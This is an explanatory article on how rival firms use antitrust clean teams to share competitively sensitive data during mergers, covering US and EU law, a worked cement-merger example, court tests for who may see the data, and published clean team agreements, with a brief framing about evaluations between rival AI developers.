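# Antitrust clean teams: how rival firms exchange competitively sensitive data, and what this suggests for evaluations between rival AI developers

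## Why rivals exchange secrets, and what competition law forbids

A company that wants to buy a competitor has to work out what the competitor is worth, and published accounts don't contain enough information for this. Much of the value lies in the competitor's contracts, including which customers have signed, at what price, for how long, and whether they may leave if the business changes hands. But the buyer's sales staff could use those details to win customers from the competitor, and the two companies must keep competing until the purchase closes, which may never happen. The usual solution is a clean team, a small group of named people who may study the rival's confidential data and who make no competitive decisions in the affected business. Competitors use clean teams in mergers and joint ventures, first to judge the deal and, after signing, to plan how they will combine.

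### The vocabulary

Due diligence is the buyer's examination of a business. The seller puts documents in a data room, once a locked office and now an access-controlled online store, where the buyer's people and advisers read them. The firm that shows its data is the disclosing party, and the firm on whose behalf others study the data is the receiving party. In a simple purchase most data flow from the target to the buyer, but in a merger of equals each firm is usually both a disclosing and a receiving party.

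Competitively sensitive information is non-public information, such as prices, costs, customers and plans, that would help a rival predict or match a firm's conduct. Much of what is in a data room, such as the head office lease or the pension scheme rules, would be of little use to a competitor. Booth's *The Importance of Clean Teams in Mergers and Acquisitions* quotes a similar definition from the 2023 guidelines of South Africa's competition authority, "important to rivalry between competing firms".

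Clean teams typically consist of outside lawyers, accountants and economists, according to Booth. Employees can also serve if they take no part in competitive decision-making, meaning decisions on pricing, sales, products or strategy that a rival's information could influence. A contract called the clean team agreement names the members and limits what they may see, use, pass on and keep. Members normally give managers an aggregated report, which combines data so that nobody should be able to recover a single firm's or customer's figures. Firms that work together for years, as in a joint venture, also need a firewall, a set of rules and access controls that keep information held by one part of an organisation from another part.

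Two unrelated practices have names similar to "clean team". In clean-room software engineering, one group of programmers takes apart a competitor's program and describes what it does, and another group, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description. The aim is to avoid copying, and with it a copyright claim. "Clean" has nearly the opposite meaning there, because it refers to the programmers who have not seen the competitor's code. In advertising, a data clean room is software into which a retailer and a website load their customer lists. Each gets back totals, such as how many people saw an advertisement and later bought the product, without reading the other's list. Members of a clean team do read the raw data, so the arrangement depends on what they later do with what they know.

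### Harm before closing, and harm if the deal collapses

Suppose one maker of cardboard boxes is negotiating to buy another, and a supermarket chain asks both for a quote. Without knowing what the target will offer, the acquirer would quote 90 cents a box to be safe. But if its sales director has read in the data room that the target plans to quote 98 cents, the director can quote 97 and still expect to win. The supermarket then pays seven cents more per box, although the two firms never agreed on a price or discussed one.

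The harm before closing is that firms compete less hard because each is less worried about what the other might do. In a blog post for deal lawyers, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accept that companies considering a merger typically have a legitimate need for detailed information about each other. But they warn that knowing a rival's prices, costs and plans can make it easier for firms to coordinate, and that the resulting harm can resemble that of an anticompetitive merger. Until the deal closes, the parties remain independent businesses, and their customers are entitled to competition between them.

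The other harm comes if the deal falls through. An authority may block it, the financing may fail, or the buyer may dislike what it finds. The target then faces a competitor that knows how far the target could cut its prices, when its big contracts expire and where it plans to expand. Even if the buyer deletes the files, its managers will still remember what they read. In an auction, the same harm can occur even when the sale succeeds, because several competitors may have studied the business and only one buys it. The FTC post cites a case about two makers of aluminium tubes, in which the Commission said that abandoning the deal might have led to "even greater and more long-lasting harm" than the exchange could do while the deal was pending.

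The firms' incentives differ between the two situations. A target will guard its secrets in case the deal fails. But softer competition before closing may benefit both companies while harming customers, who have no say in the deal. The target's caution is therefore not enough protection, and the law adds its own.

### Two kinds of rule

One kind of rule bans anticompetitive agreements and exchanges, whether or not one firm is buying another. In the United States, the oldest is section 1 of the Sherman Act. As printed by FindLaw, it outlaws any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade between the states or with other countries, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, and possible prison time. Courts have long read it to cover only unreasonable restraints. They condemn price fixing outright, but they usually judge an exchange of information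 by its purpose and likely effects, an approach called the rule of reason. The distinction matters because exchanging information does not always raise prices. A firm that learns a rival's price may undercut it, and comparisons with competitors can help a company find waste.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair methods of competition", and only the FTC brings cases under it. The FTC explains in its guide to the antitrust laws that every violation of the Sherman Act also violates the FTC Act. The FTC Act also covers harmful practices that fit none of the Sherman Act's categories.

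The European Union's counterpart is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). It prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is coordination that stops short of an agreement, and a single exchange of information can qualify. EU courts presume that a company that received a rival's plans and stayed in the market took them into account, unless it proves otherwise. It is therefore risky for a sales director to receive a rival's price list, even if the director never uses it. Article 101 can still permit cooperation whose benefits outweigh the restriction and reach consumers.

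The other kind of rule concerns timing. Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*), the parties to a large enough deal must notify the authorities and then wait. The lowest threshold has been $133.9 million since February 2026, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners. The wait is normally 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer. If the authorities ask for more documents, it can last until up to 30 days after the parties supply them, and in practice that takes months. The companies must stay independent during the wait. A buyer that takes control early, or coordinates with the target as if the deal had closed, commits what lawyers call gun jumping. The penalty can reach $54,540 a day, though Chambers notes that the authorities mostly settle for far less.

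Article 7 of the EU Merger Regulation similarly bars companies from implementing a deal that falls under the Regulation until the European Commission has cleared it. Fines for breaking Article 7 or Article 101 can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

### Why an exchange can break one rule and not the other

A timing rule prevents control of the target from changing hands while officials review the deal, and a ban on anticompetitive exchange keeps rivals uncertain about each other.

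If two chief executives discussing a merger tell each other their lowest prices and planned discounts but keep running their own companies, there may be no gun jumping because control has not changed hands. The exchange can still be illegal. The FTC once charged a hair transplant company over such conversations without challenging the merger itself. The Sherman Act also applies to exchanges during talks that break down before anyone files a notification, and during deals too small to require one, even though no waiting period ever applies in those cases.

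A waiting period can also bind two companies that have never competed, because the US filing thresholds do not depend on market share. A mining group that bought a chain of restaurants and started running it on day ten of the 30-day waiting period would be gun jumping, even though neither company could learn anything from the other that would weaken competition. In a 2018 case about the accountancy firms EY and KPMG in Denmark, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 7 applies only to steps that contribute to a lasting change of control. Other coordination between the merging firms is judged under Article 101 and may be lawful.

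Some conduct breaks both rules. A buyer that insists on approving the target's larger discounts takes over part of the target's business, learns its prices and removes a competitor from those sales. FTC staff believe that exchanging sensitive information can contribute to gun jumping, but that gun jumping typically also involves actual coordination.

### A precaution that gives no immunity

A clean team addresses the exchange of information, not control over the target, so it offers little protection if the buyer starts vetting the target's contracts with customers. Even for exchanges of information, neither American nor European law treats a clean team as a defence in itself. The FTC staff recommend using clean teams and outside consultants, and keeping anyone responsible for "competitive planning, pricing, or strategy" off the team. But they add that whether such safeguards work "will depend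 on the facts and circumstances of each case".

A well-run clean team helps the parties show that the exchange had a legitimate purpose and that the data never reached anyone able to exploit them. Running it badly may count against them, because the clean team agreement records what they knew they should do. FTC staff say they may open a separate investigation if documents suggest that merging firms did not follow their own protocols. Approval of the deal does not remove the legal risk, because under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act the authorities' decision to let a waiting period expire does not bar later proceedings under any other law.

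### The missing American guidance

For decades, American antitrust enforcers published guidance on information exchanges between competitors. The most specific was a set of policy statements written for health care. It included a numerical safety zone for shared data, which lawyers in other industries also relied on. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 both agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. The FTC's vote was 3–2, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024).

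In the joint statement, the Justice Department (2024) and the FTC argued that the guidelines had fallen behind the case law and did not address artificial intelligence or pricing algorithms. They also saw a risk of "creating safe harbors that have no basis in federal antitrust statutes", and told businesses to consult the statutes and cases instead. They kept a related policy statement, under which properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should raise no antitrust concern.

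Under new leadership, the FTC and the Justice Department changed course and opened a public inquiry into replacement guidance on 23 February 2026. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, complained that the withdrawal had left "millions of businesses in the dark". An FTC (2026) notice later extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May. The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement seems to have appeared by late 2026.

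Settlements offer some clues in the meantime. The Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed data from meat processors and sold reports back to them. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* describes the proposed consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as a binding order. The decree would end the company's reports on meat prices and require the data in its remaining reports to be at least 45 days old on average. The law firm infers that enforcers worry most about rivals using each other's data for immediate decisions on price and output. This inference is reasonable, but a decree binds only its parties, and this one covers a standing industry service, which is very different from a one-off exchange under a clean team agreement.

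Europe has no such gap, because the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, have a chapter on information exchange and mention clean teams as a way to limit access. In the United States, the gap matters more for rivals that cooperate without merging, for whom the 2000 guidelines were written, than for merging firms, which can still consult the FTC staff's advice.

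AI developers that want to work together on safety are in that position. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market research group, used the public inquiry to ask for guidance on such work. A senior American official has said that enforcers need to hear more about these collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that private plaintiffs already sued the four companies in September, accusing them of coordinating to slow AI development. This is so far only an allegation.

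In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities should get special treatment. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, but many wanted guidance, and several pointed to business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would currently challenge a specific plan. One panellist doubted that the law lets anyone weigh a safety benefit against a loss of competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as an excuse for professional engineers' ban on competitive bidding. That objection applies directly to an agreement to hold back products. It need not apply to testing a rival's model, as long as each company continues to decide for itself what to build and sell, but the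 testers would still learn about a competitor's product.

Rival AI developers, or rival states, may want to evaluate each other's models with structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The tester needs enough access to believe the result, and the owner needs to know that nothing the tester learns will help build a competing model. Companies that have good reason to distrust each other use clean teams to exchange sensitive data. Which parts of that arrangement could meet both needs, and where would it fail?

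## Deciding which data are sensitive and who may see them

Alder, a hypothetical cement producer, wants to buy Birch, one of its four competitors in the region. Cement is heavy and cheap, so trucking it far costs more than it is worth, and local builders buy almost all of theirs from these five companies. Alder sells about 30 per cent of the region's cement and Birch about 20 per cent. One producer's cement is much like another's, so they compete mainly on price and reliable delivery. Before anyone drafts a clean team agreement, the two companies must settle which of Birch's records need its protection and who on Alder's side can safely read them.

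When the FTC challenged Lehigh Portland Cement's purchases of several ready-mix concrete companies, it subpoenaed such records, at Lehigh's request, from other concrete producers that competed with Lehigh or might do so. The producers fought the subpoenas in the D.C. Circuit in *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Crowther* (1970), although they did not object to all disclosure.

### Sorting ten of Birch's records

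According to the law firm WSGR, sensitive information usually concerns something companies compete on, is recent or about the future, is detailed down to a particular plant or customer, and isn't available to competitors elsewhere. Information also tends to be more sensitive when there are fewer competitors. In a market with fifty sellers, Alder would learn little from Birch's price for one customer about the offer it has to beat next week, but with only five sellers, Birch may well be making that offer.

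How old data must be before they stop being sensitive depends on how often prices change. *Risk minimization measures regarding merger-related exchange of information under EU competition law* (Jurić, 2022) reports a general rule that data more than a year old count as historical. The proposed Agri Stats settlement in the United States would allow data that are 45 days old on average. Neither number is easy to apply to cement. If Birch's customers sign three-year contracts, a price from eighteen months ago may still be the price they pay today.

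Birch's lawyers might sort ten of its records as follows. "Open" means Alder's whole deal team may read the record. If Birch is still holding back a record at signing, it will not share it until the deal closes.

| Birch's record | At first bids | Shortly before signing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts, last three years | Open | Open | Totals for the whole company, about past years |
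| Headcount by department, employee benefits | Open | Open | Cement buyers don't choose a supplier on these |
| Quarry permits and safety records | Open | Open | Partly public, with little bearing on prices |
| Tonnes sold in each district, three years ago | Clean team | Clean team | Old, but some districts have a single large buyer, and buyers seldom switch among five sellers |
| Average price per tonne, last year | Clean team | Clean team | No customer names, but recent, and a useful guide to Birch's next offer when so few companies sell the same product |
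| Current cost per tonne at each kiln | Held back | Clean team | Current and specific to a plant; reveals how far Birch could cut its price |
| Contracts with the ten largest customers | Held back | Clean team, with names masked | Current prices and expiry dates for customers that Alder also wants |
| Five-year plan, including a possible new kiln | Held back | Clean team | About the future; Alder could expand first, or decide that it need not |
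| Dates of next year's kiln shutdowns | Held back | Held back | Exact and about the future; with few other suppliers, Alder could charge more in those weeks |
| Prices for tenders still open | Held back | Held back | Alder may be bidding for the same jobs |

Practitioners use similar tiers, though no statute requires them. The consultancy guide *Post-Merger Integration* divides information into general, clean team and restricted tiers, and puts even aggregated costs and profit margins in the clean team tier.

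Sorting records one at a time can miss what they reveal together. Suppose Birch's accounts show revenue of $108 million last year, all from cement, and its safety file reports six accidents, at a rate of five per million tonnes. Anyone with both documents can work out that Birch sold roughly 1.2 million tonnes at an average price of about $90 per tonne, which only the clean team is supposed to know. Birch could fix this particular leak by deleting the accident rate. FTC staff advise sellers to check whether bidders could combine documents in this way, including schedules added to the data room later.

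Masking names is also less reliable in a market with five producers than in one with fifty. If "Customer C" takes 80,000 tonnes a year for a dam, everyone selling cement in the region knows who it is. The FTC staff therefore want greater care with redaction where a market has only a few well-known players and some of them are considering a bid. Birch might have to replace the tonnage with a range, or let only outside lawyers read that contract.

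The open tenders are the clearest case for refusal. Kramer Levin, a law firm, quotes a 2003 Justice Department statement that competitors should not, as a general rule, obtain prospective prices for specific customers before a merger closes. Yet the department had accepted a year earlier that a buyer may need to know about pending contracts to value a business. Birch can meet much of that need by telling the clean team the total tonnage it is bidding for and the share of bids it usually wins. General answers can also help if the exchange is challenged in court. In a 2011 case that Kramer Levin cites, a federal appeals court found that an exchange of pricing information looked more like innocent due diligence than conspiracy, partly because the target had answered in general terms and had sometimes given less than the buyer requested.

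### From first bids to closing

Birch's owners will probably approach several buyers. The first round might include Alder and another of the five producers, as well as an investment fund that owns no cement business. FTC staff recommend sharing less at this stage, because more companies are looking and they need less detail to decide whether to bid. But Naughton (2006) writes in *Gun-Jumping and Premerger Information Exchange* that antitrust risks are minimal unless the parties compete. Birch could therefore show the fund its kiln costs in the first round, although it might refuse for commercial reasons.

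By the last weeks before signing, only Alder remains, and it has to commit to a price. The clean team now receives the kiln costs, large contracts and five-year plan. If operating staff must see something sensitive before Alder can decide, Kramer Levin recommends waiting until as close to signing as practical, and suggests an oral presentation may be better than documents. An engineer who hears that a kiln needs replacing within four years can advise on the purchase without receiving a table of monthly costs.

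Lawyers disagree about whether the limits on sharing should loosen after signing. Kramer Levin argues that the need for information grows as closing approaches, and that the limits could be relaxed once regulators have approved the deal and no other obstacles remain. Naughton thinks the law may allow more sharing before signing than after it. Before signing, a buyer needs certain facts to value the business, and the few people who read them often have little to do with daily sales. Planning the combined company involves more people, many of them closer to customers, who often have less need for the same facts.

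Naughton and Kramer Levin disagree less than they seem to, because Naughton's argument fits the months of regulatory review and Kramer Levin's fits the last days. During the review, the staff planning a joint fleet of cement trucks need Birch's delivery points and tonnages but not its prices, so the people who valued the contracts shouldn't pass them the whole file.

Birch may sometimes refuse to share data for reasons other than competition law. Naughton points out that a seller worried about the deal failing may become "a champion of the antitrust laws" and overstate the legal risk. Alder's lawyers can test a refusal by asking whether the valuation depends on the record, and whether older or aggregated figures would be enough.

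### Who could do the reading

According to WSGR, outside advisers can work alongside members of the buyer's deal team, or they can read the data alone and give the buyer a high-level assessment, so that nobody at the company receives the sensitive material directly.

Outside lawyers are the easiest for Birch to accept. They don't sell cement, and a lawyer who breaks a promise of confidentiality risks professional discipline. They are good at finding the clause that lets a customer leave after a change of ownership, but most can't tell whether a kiln is running well, and their hours are expensive. Economists and accountants can build the valuation model. The best of them may already know the industry from working for other cement companies, which is also a reason for caution, since their next client may be one of Birch's competitors. (Researchers have tried to measure how much information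 leaks through shared advisers.)

A retired plant manager could explain the kiln data in an afternoon, probably for less than a consulting firm would charge. Whether the manager is independent depends on their remaining ties to Alder. Someone who left three years ago and no longer works in the industry is a good candidate, but someone who still holds a large block of Alder's shares and has lunch with its sales director every week is too close to the company.

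Alder's own finance staff add the least in fees, and they know how Alder calculates its costs, which helps the team estimate savings from combining the companies. But afterward they will go back to working near the people who set prices. Whether that rules them out depends on their jobs, and American courts have a test for this.

### The test of competitive decision-making

The test comes from lawsuits, in which a company's lawyers may need a competitor's confidential records to argue their case. The Federal Circuit's *U.S. Steel Corporation v. United States* (1984) was a dispute over steel imports that involved foreign producers' confidential data. The trade court let the parties' outside lawyers read the data but did not let U.S. Steel's in-house lawyers see it. It accepted that the in-house lawyers took no part in competitive decisions, but it worried that they might accidentally disclose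 the data within the company and could later move into other roles.

The appeals court held that a judge can't exclude lawyers merely because they are employees, and must look at what each lawyer actually does. It noted that some outside lawyers sit on their clients' boards, and that people move between law firms and the companies they advise. In this case, hiring new outside lawyers late in a very complex lawsuit would also have been an extreme hardship. The court did not order access, but sent the question back for a decision on the facts.

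A footnote defines competitive decision-making as shorthand for a lawyer's "activities, association, and relationship with a client" that involve "advice and participation" in decisions, such as pricing or product design, made in light of similar information about a competitor. A lawyer can therefore be involved in competitive decision-making by advising on these decisions, even without the authority to make them. The definition covers only decisions that a competitor's information could affect, so choosing an insurer for the head office would not normally qualify.

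In Alder's finance department, the test would probably admit a treasurer who arranges loans but exclude an analyst who works out the lowest acceptable margin for each bid, even though the sales director makes the final decision. Some merger settlements use a narrower exclusion. An order that Kramer Levin quotes bars disclosure to employees "directly responsible" for the marketing, pricing or sales of competing products, and Mondaq describes a proposed Justice Department judgment with a similar limit. Under that wording, the analyst might be allowed to see the data. Alder would be wiser to use the broader test, since the analyst could use Birch's costs on the next bid.

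Judges in merger cases can be strict about excluding lawyers who take part in competitive decision-making. The FTC sued in 2015 to stop Sysco, a food distributor, from buying its competitor US Foods, and the evidence included confidential material from other companies. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Sysco Corporation* (2015), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let Sysco and US Foods each nominate up to two in-house lawyers for access to it. The nominees had to swear that they took no part in competitive decision-making. Nobody objected to three of the four, and the judge admitted them.

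The fourth was Sysco's chief legal officer. The judge expressed no doubt about the officer's integrity, and accepted that the officer had no final say over pricing, purchasing or marketing. But the officer belonged to the executive team, which might discuss all three at its weekly meetings, and also ran Sysco's acquisitions, which meant assessing competitors as possible targets. The judge decided that these roles put the officer too close to competitive decisions, and refused access.

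The judge added precautions for the three who were given access. They had to read the material on a secure platform with individual logins, or at their outside lawyers' offices. Anyone who broke the order risked a fine of up to $250,000, which the company could not reimburse, and lawyers could also face professional discipline.

The decision is awkward for clean teams because the head of acquisitions is the natural leader of a deal team. Alder's head of acquisitions would want to read Birch's contracts to value them, which is legitimate. But if the deal fails, the same person may later bid against Birch for another cement company, or make a lower offer for Birch itself. The cautious choice is to give the head of acquisitions only the clean team's conclusions and keep the contracts with people who will not work on the next deal.

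The test leaves plenty of room for argument, as in the FTC's lawsuit against U.S. Anesthesia Partners (USAP), a chain of anaesthesia practices. The FTC (2024) acknowledged that in-house lawyers are not automatically barred from seeing sensitive material, but said that courts routinely restrict their access in government antitrust cases. USAP (2024) replied by citing earlier cases in which in-house lawyers had gained access, and asked the court to balance the risk of disclosure against other factors. Both sides accepted that a lawyer's role in competitive decisions matters.

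A defendant also has an argument for access that a buyer lacks. The Sysco judge thought it unfair for a government to block a private deal using evidence that only the defendants' outside lawyers could see. Alder has no comparable right to see Birch's contracts. If Birch has doubts about one of Alder's employees, it can refuse that person access, and Alder can nominate someone else or abandon the deal.

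The dissenting judge in the U.S. Steel case objected to the whole approach because he feared that inquiries into individual lawyers would make lawsuits longer and costlier, and could turn into attacks on the lawyers' ability to resist pressure from their employers. As one alternative, he suggested having an impartial expert, acceptable to both sides, read the documents and tell the court what they showed without disclosing business secrets. A clean team made up only of third parties works in much the same way.

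### What people can't forget

The test assumes that honest people may misuse information without meaning to. The best-known statement of this worry is in the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Exxon Corporation* (1980). Exxon had bought Reliance, whose drives business made a product that Exxon was also planning to sell. While the FTC challenged the purchase, a court ordered Exxon to keep the drives business separate, in case Exxon later had to sell it.

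Exxon wanted two of its in-house lawyers to see that business's sensitive information. One had sat on the board of the Exxon subsidiary that held the competing technology, and the parties disagreed about the other's role. The appeals court upheld the decision to refuse them access. The judges wrote that, however good a person's intentions, it is very difficult "for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information ...". Years after a forced sale, the two lawyers might still be advising Exxon on how to compete.

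Thirty years later, the Federal Circuit quoted the sentence with approval in *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010). The Exxon judges had taken it from the FTC's argument and cited no research on memory, yet courts have treated it almost as a finding of fact. The claim is still plausible. Someone who has read that Birch can make cement for $62 a tonne will find it hard to guess Birch's costs in a pricing meeting as though they had not seen the number. Afterwards, nobody in the meeting, perhaps not even that person, could say whether the number had affected the guess.

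But poor control over memory can't by itself justify treating employees and outsiders differently, because outside lawyers have the same limitation. The trade court in the U.S. Steel case thought that nobody could keep several volumes of confidential data in a separate mental category, and it admitted outside lawyers only because a trial would otherwise be impossible. Employees have more opportunity to use what they remember. An outside lawyer who never advises on cement prices may remember Birch's costs for years without harming Birch, so the safeguards have to cover people's later work as well as their current jobs.

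### Reassignment bans and cooling-off periods

A reassignment ban stops clean team members from moving into pricing, sales or strategy while the deal is pending. A cooling-off period extends the ban for some time after their access ends. Both address the trade court's worry in the U.S. Steel case that employees with harmless jobs would later move to other ones. If Alder promises that its treasurer will not become sales director next spring, Birch has less reason to exclude the treasurer now.

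Good evidence on how often companies use such periods is scarce. VectorShift's *Clean team*, a glossary entry from a software vendor, says that in-house members often agree to stay out of pricing or sales roles for a time. The FTC staff's advice on clean teams does not mention the practice. Courts have dealt with a similar practice in patent cases, where a lawyer who reads a competitor's technical secrets during a lawsuit might then shape the client's patent applications to cover the competitor's products. An order called a prosecution bar prevents this ("prosecution" is lawyers' term for the work of obtaining a patent).

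In the Deutsche Bank case, an interim order barred lawyers from working on patents for a type of financial service that moves customers' deposits between accounts. The bar lasted for the lawsuit, including appeals, and one calendar year afterward. The lead lawyer for the company that had sued the bank wanted an exemption. The Federal Circuit set a standard and told the lower court to reconsider. Whoever wants a bar must show that the information that triggers it, the work it forbids, its length and its subject all reasonably match the risk. A lawyer who wants an exemption must show that the patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decisions on the same subject, and that losing the lawyer would hurt the client more than accidental use of the information would hurt the other side.

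Juo and Pitman (2010), in *A Prosecution Bar in Patent Litigation Should Be the Exception*, oppose making such bars routine. They write that some courts regarded all patent prosecution as competitive, while others required evidence about the particular lawyer. The Federal Circuit took the second view. A lawyer who only files paperwork poses little risk, while one who decides what a patent should cover poses much more.

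The same four points would help Alder and Birch set a cooling-off period. If most of Birch's contracts are renewed every year, its prices will be largely out of date after twelve months, so a one-year ban on working in cement sales or pricing is reasonable for someone who saw them. Kiln costs change more slowly, so someone who studied those might need a longer ban. The plan for a new kiln stops being sensitive once Birch announces it. A ban on all commercial work at Alder would be too broad if Alder also runs a timber business in which Birch has no interest.

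These bans have drawbacks that a fee estimate leaves out. If the deal closes, the bans lose most of their purpose because Birch is no longer a competitor. If it fails, Alder has no new business and can't move several capable employees into the jobs where it may need them. An analyst who hopes to run a sales region will hesitate to join the team. The Deutsche Bank judges noticed a similar problem with patent lawyers, whose value to a client often comes from the same qualities that create the risk.

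A large company can cope with this, but a small one may have nobody eligible. Suppose Alder had forty employees. The owner would approve every large quote, the finance director would calculate the margins, and the plant manager would promise the delivery dates. All three would take part in competitive decisions, and nobody else at Alder could judge what Birch is worth. The owner would have to pay outsiders to assess Birch and rely largely on their judgment, or settle for less information and offer a lower price to cover the risk.

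European guidance gives companies little help with these decisions. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) regretted that the European Commission's revised guidelines say so little about clean teams. While those guidelines were still in draft, JD Supra's *Clean teams in M&A transactions* identified open questions about who may join a clean team and which data only the team may see.

### When the team misreads the data

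Keeping the data from everyone who sets prices also keeps it from people who understand those prices. Kramer Levin notes that information may not reach the staff best placed to direct the integration of the two companies. It can also fail to reach the people best placed to help with the valuation.

Suppose the clean team finds that Birch charges an average of $90 a tonne, while Alder charges $84. An accountant new to the industry might conclude that Birch earns $6 more on every tonne and raise Alder's offer accordingly. A cement salesperson would first ask whether the prices include delivery. If only Birch's price does, and delivery costs Birch $12 a tonne, then Birch earns $78 a tonne, $6 less than Alder. On sales of 1.2 million tonnes a year, the accountant would overstate Birch's annual income by $14.4 million.

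This is a good reason to include someone who knows the industry on the team, but seldom a reason to include sales staff. The retired plant manager would probably know about delivery charges, and could also tell a worn-out kiln from one that was expensive last year because of planned repairs. Alder's sales staff can help without seeing Birch's data by explaining to the team how cement contracts usually work and what Alder's own figures include. But information must pass only from the sales staff to the team. If a team member asks why a customer beside the river would get a 10 per cent discount, the salesperson learns something about Birch's prices.

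Some judgements will still be worse because the sales director can't see Birch's contracts. Whether Birch's largest customer is likely to renew depends on personal relationships and old grievances that aren't in the contract but that the director may know well. Alder can ask the director to assess all the region's large buyers, without saying which of them matter to the valuation, and have the clean team compare the answers with Birch's contracts. This takes longer than showing the director the contracts and sometimes produces a worse estimate. While Alder and Birch are still competing for those customers, Alder has to accept that risk or allow for it in the price.

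## Writing the agreement, running the data room and ending access

Once Alder and Birch have settled who may read which records, their lawyers write the rules into a clean team agreement. Most of these agreements stay private, but companies involved in British takeovers sometimes have to publish theirs. Intertek, a British company that tests and certifies products, published its *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) with EQT, a Swedish investment firm that was considering an offer for it. EQT's funds own many other companies, so the agreement also covers any EQT business that competes with Intertek.

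The two had signed a general confidentiality agreement five days earlier, and anyone handling the most sensitive files has to follow both contracts. Because overlapping contracts can conflict, a note in the New York City Bar Association's *Model Unilateral NDA* (2023) urges lawyers to coordinate them. It cites a lawsuit between the building-materials companies Martin Marietta and Vulcan in which mismatched terms caused trouble.

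### Who joins, and what they may do

The Intertek agreement has annexes for the names of clean team members. To add an employee, EQT sends Intertek the person's name and job and confirms that they qualify. Intertek may not unreasonably refuse, and if it doesn't reply within twelve hours, it is deemed to have consented. A request sent after 8 p.m. counts as sent at 8 the next morning. But one sent at 7.59 p.m. is approved by default at 7.59 a.m., possibly before anyone at Intertek has read it, and the clause makes no exception for weekends. The deadline may be this short because British rules normally give a publicly named bidder 28 days to make a firm offer or withdraw.

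Tinicum's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026), written for a possible bid by two investment firms for the aerospace supplier Senior, also requires written consent but sets no deadline, so silence never counts as consent. Birch would be safer with that version, since FTC staff want outside lawyers to vet late additions too. Most of the other wording matches Intertek's, probably because the lawyers started from the same template. The two contracts are therefore weaker evidence of general practice than two independently written ones would be.

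Outside advisers face lighter checks. EQT has to name only the firm, and one email can confirm that all the firm's clean team members accept the rules, so Intertek may never learn which accountants read its contracts. Some brewers have been stricter. AB InBev's *Clean Team Confidentiality Agreement* (2015) with its competitor Molson Coors required each member to sign a personal undertaking, which makes it hard to claim later that nobody had explained the rules. A later agreement between AB InBev, SABMiller and Asahi restricted certain files to outside advisers whom the other parties had approved and listed.

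Intertek and EQT must choose members who, from the day they join, take no part in pricing, sales, marketing, research or strategy in areas where the two sides compete. The restriction covers only "actual competitors", so it would not apply to an EQT company that was about to enter one of Intertek's markets. Both sides can agree in writing to show limited information to someone whose job would normally exclude them, if competition law allows it. This helps when only one engineer understands a particular laboratory, but frequent exceptions would leave the rule with little effect.

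If the deal fails, members must stay out of those jobs for twelve months. For someone who leaves the team early, the twelve months start on the day they last had access, so a manager who wants an analyst back has a reason to take them off the team as soon as their part is finished.

The team may use the data to evaluate and negotiate the deal, plan the integration and prepare filings for regulators. Under the same wording, Alder's team could use Birch's kiln costs to value Birch but not to set a savings target for Alder's own kilns. The list of permitted uses is broad, and a person Birch admits for one task could end up helping with another, so the agreement lets the parties set up several clean teams, such as one for the valuation and another for the truck fleet.

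Intertek decides which of its files need this protection, as long as it acts reasonably and in good faith, and it can also refuse to share a file. Its examples include prices, lost bids, salaries and unannounced research. Atlas Holdings' *Clean Team Agreement* (2025), for its purchase talks with the banknote printer De La Rue, also covers products up or down the supply chain from De La Rue's, which makes sense because a supplier that knows a customer's costs can use them when negotiating prices.

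### Reports, breaches and remedies

Before a clean team member reports anything based on Intertek's files to EQT's managers, EQT's outside competition lawyers must review the draft, and they can have details removed or combined. Under the Intertek agreement, information that can't be made safe to share this way stays with the team. The lawyers have good reason to be strict, since their client could face an investigation. But they work for the company that wants the report, and they may not recognise a detail that would identify one of Intertek's customers. When AB InBev planned its combination with SABMiller, lawyers for both companies had to approve aggregated updates before other planners could see them. Having both sides approve takes longer, but the target's lawyers are more likely to notice, for example, that a district has only one customer.

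A stricter example is Advanced Medical Solutions' *Regulatory Clean Team Agreement* (2026), which the British medical products company made with a possible buyer, the American adhesives maker H.B. Fuller. It allows only outside lawyers, economists and other experts on the team, and only for work on competition and regulatory questions. They may advise Fuller, but not in a way that lets it "deduce or calculate" the restricted data. Two named lawyers at Ashurst, one of Fuller's law firms, check all the team's advice before Fuller receives it.

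Lawyers normally have a duty to tell a client anything relevant they know, so Fuller's chief executive could have demanded the data from the company's own lawyers. To prevent this, the agreement requires Fuller to waive its right to that information in a letter to the Takeover Panel, which supervises British takeovers. Fuller also confirms that no director or employee will see the data until the offer becomes unconditional. This restriction matters to the Panel because a rival bidder can normally ask a British target for whatever it gave the first bidder, even if the rival bidder competes with the target. The Panel makes an exception for regulatory data that stays with outside advisers.

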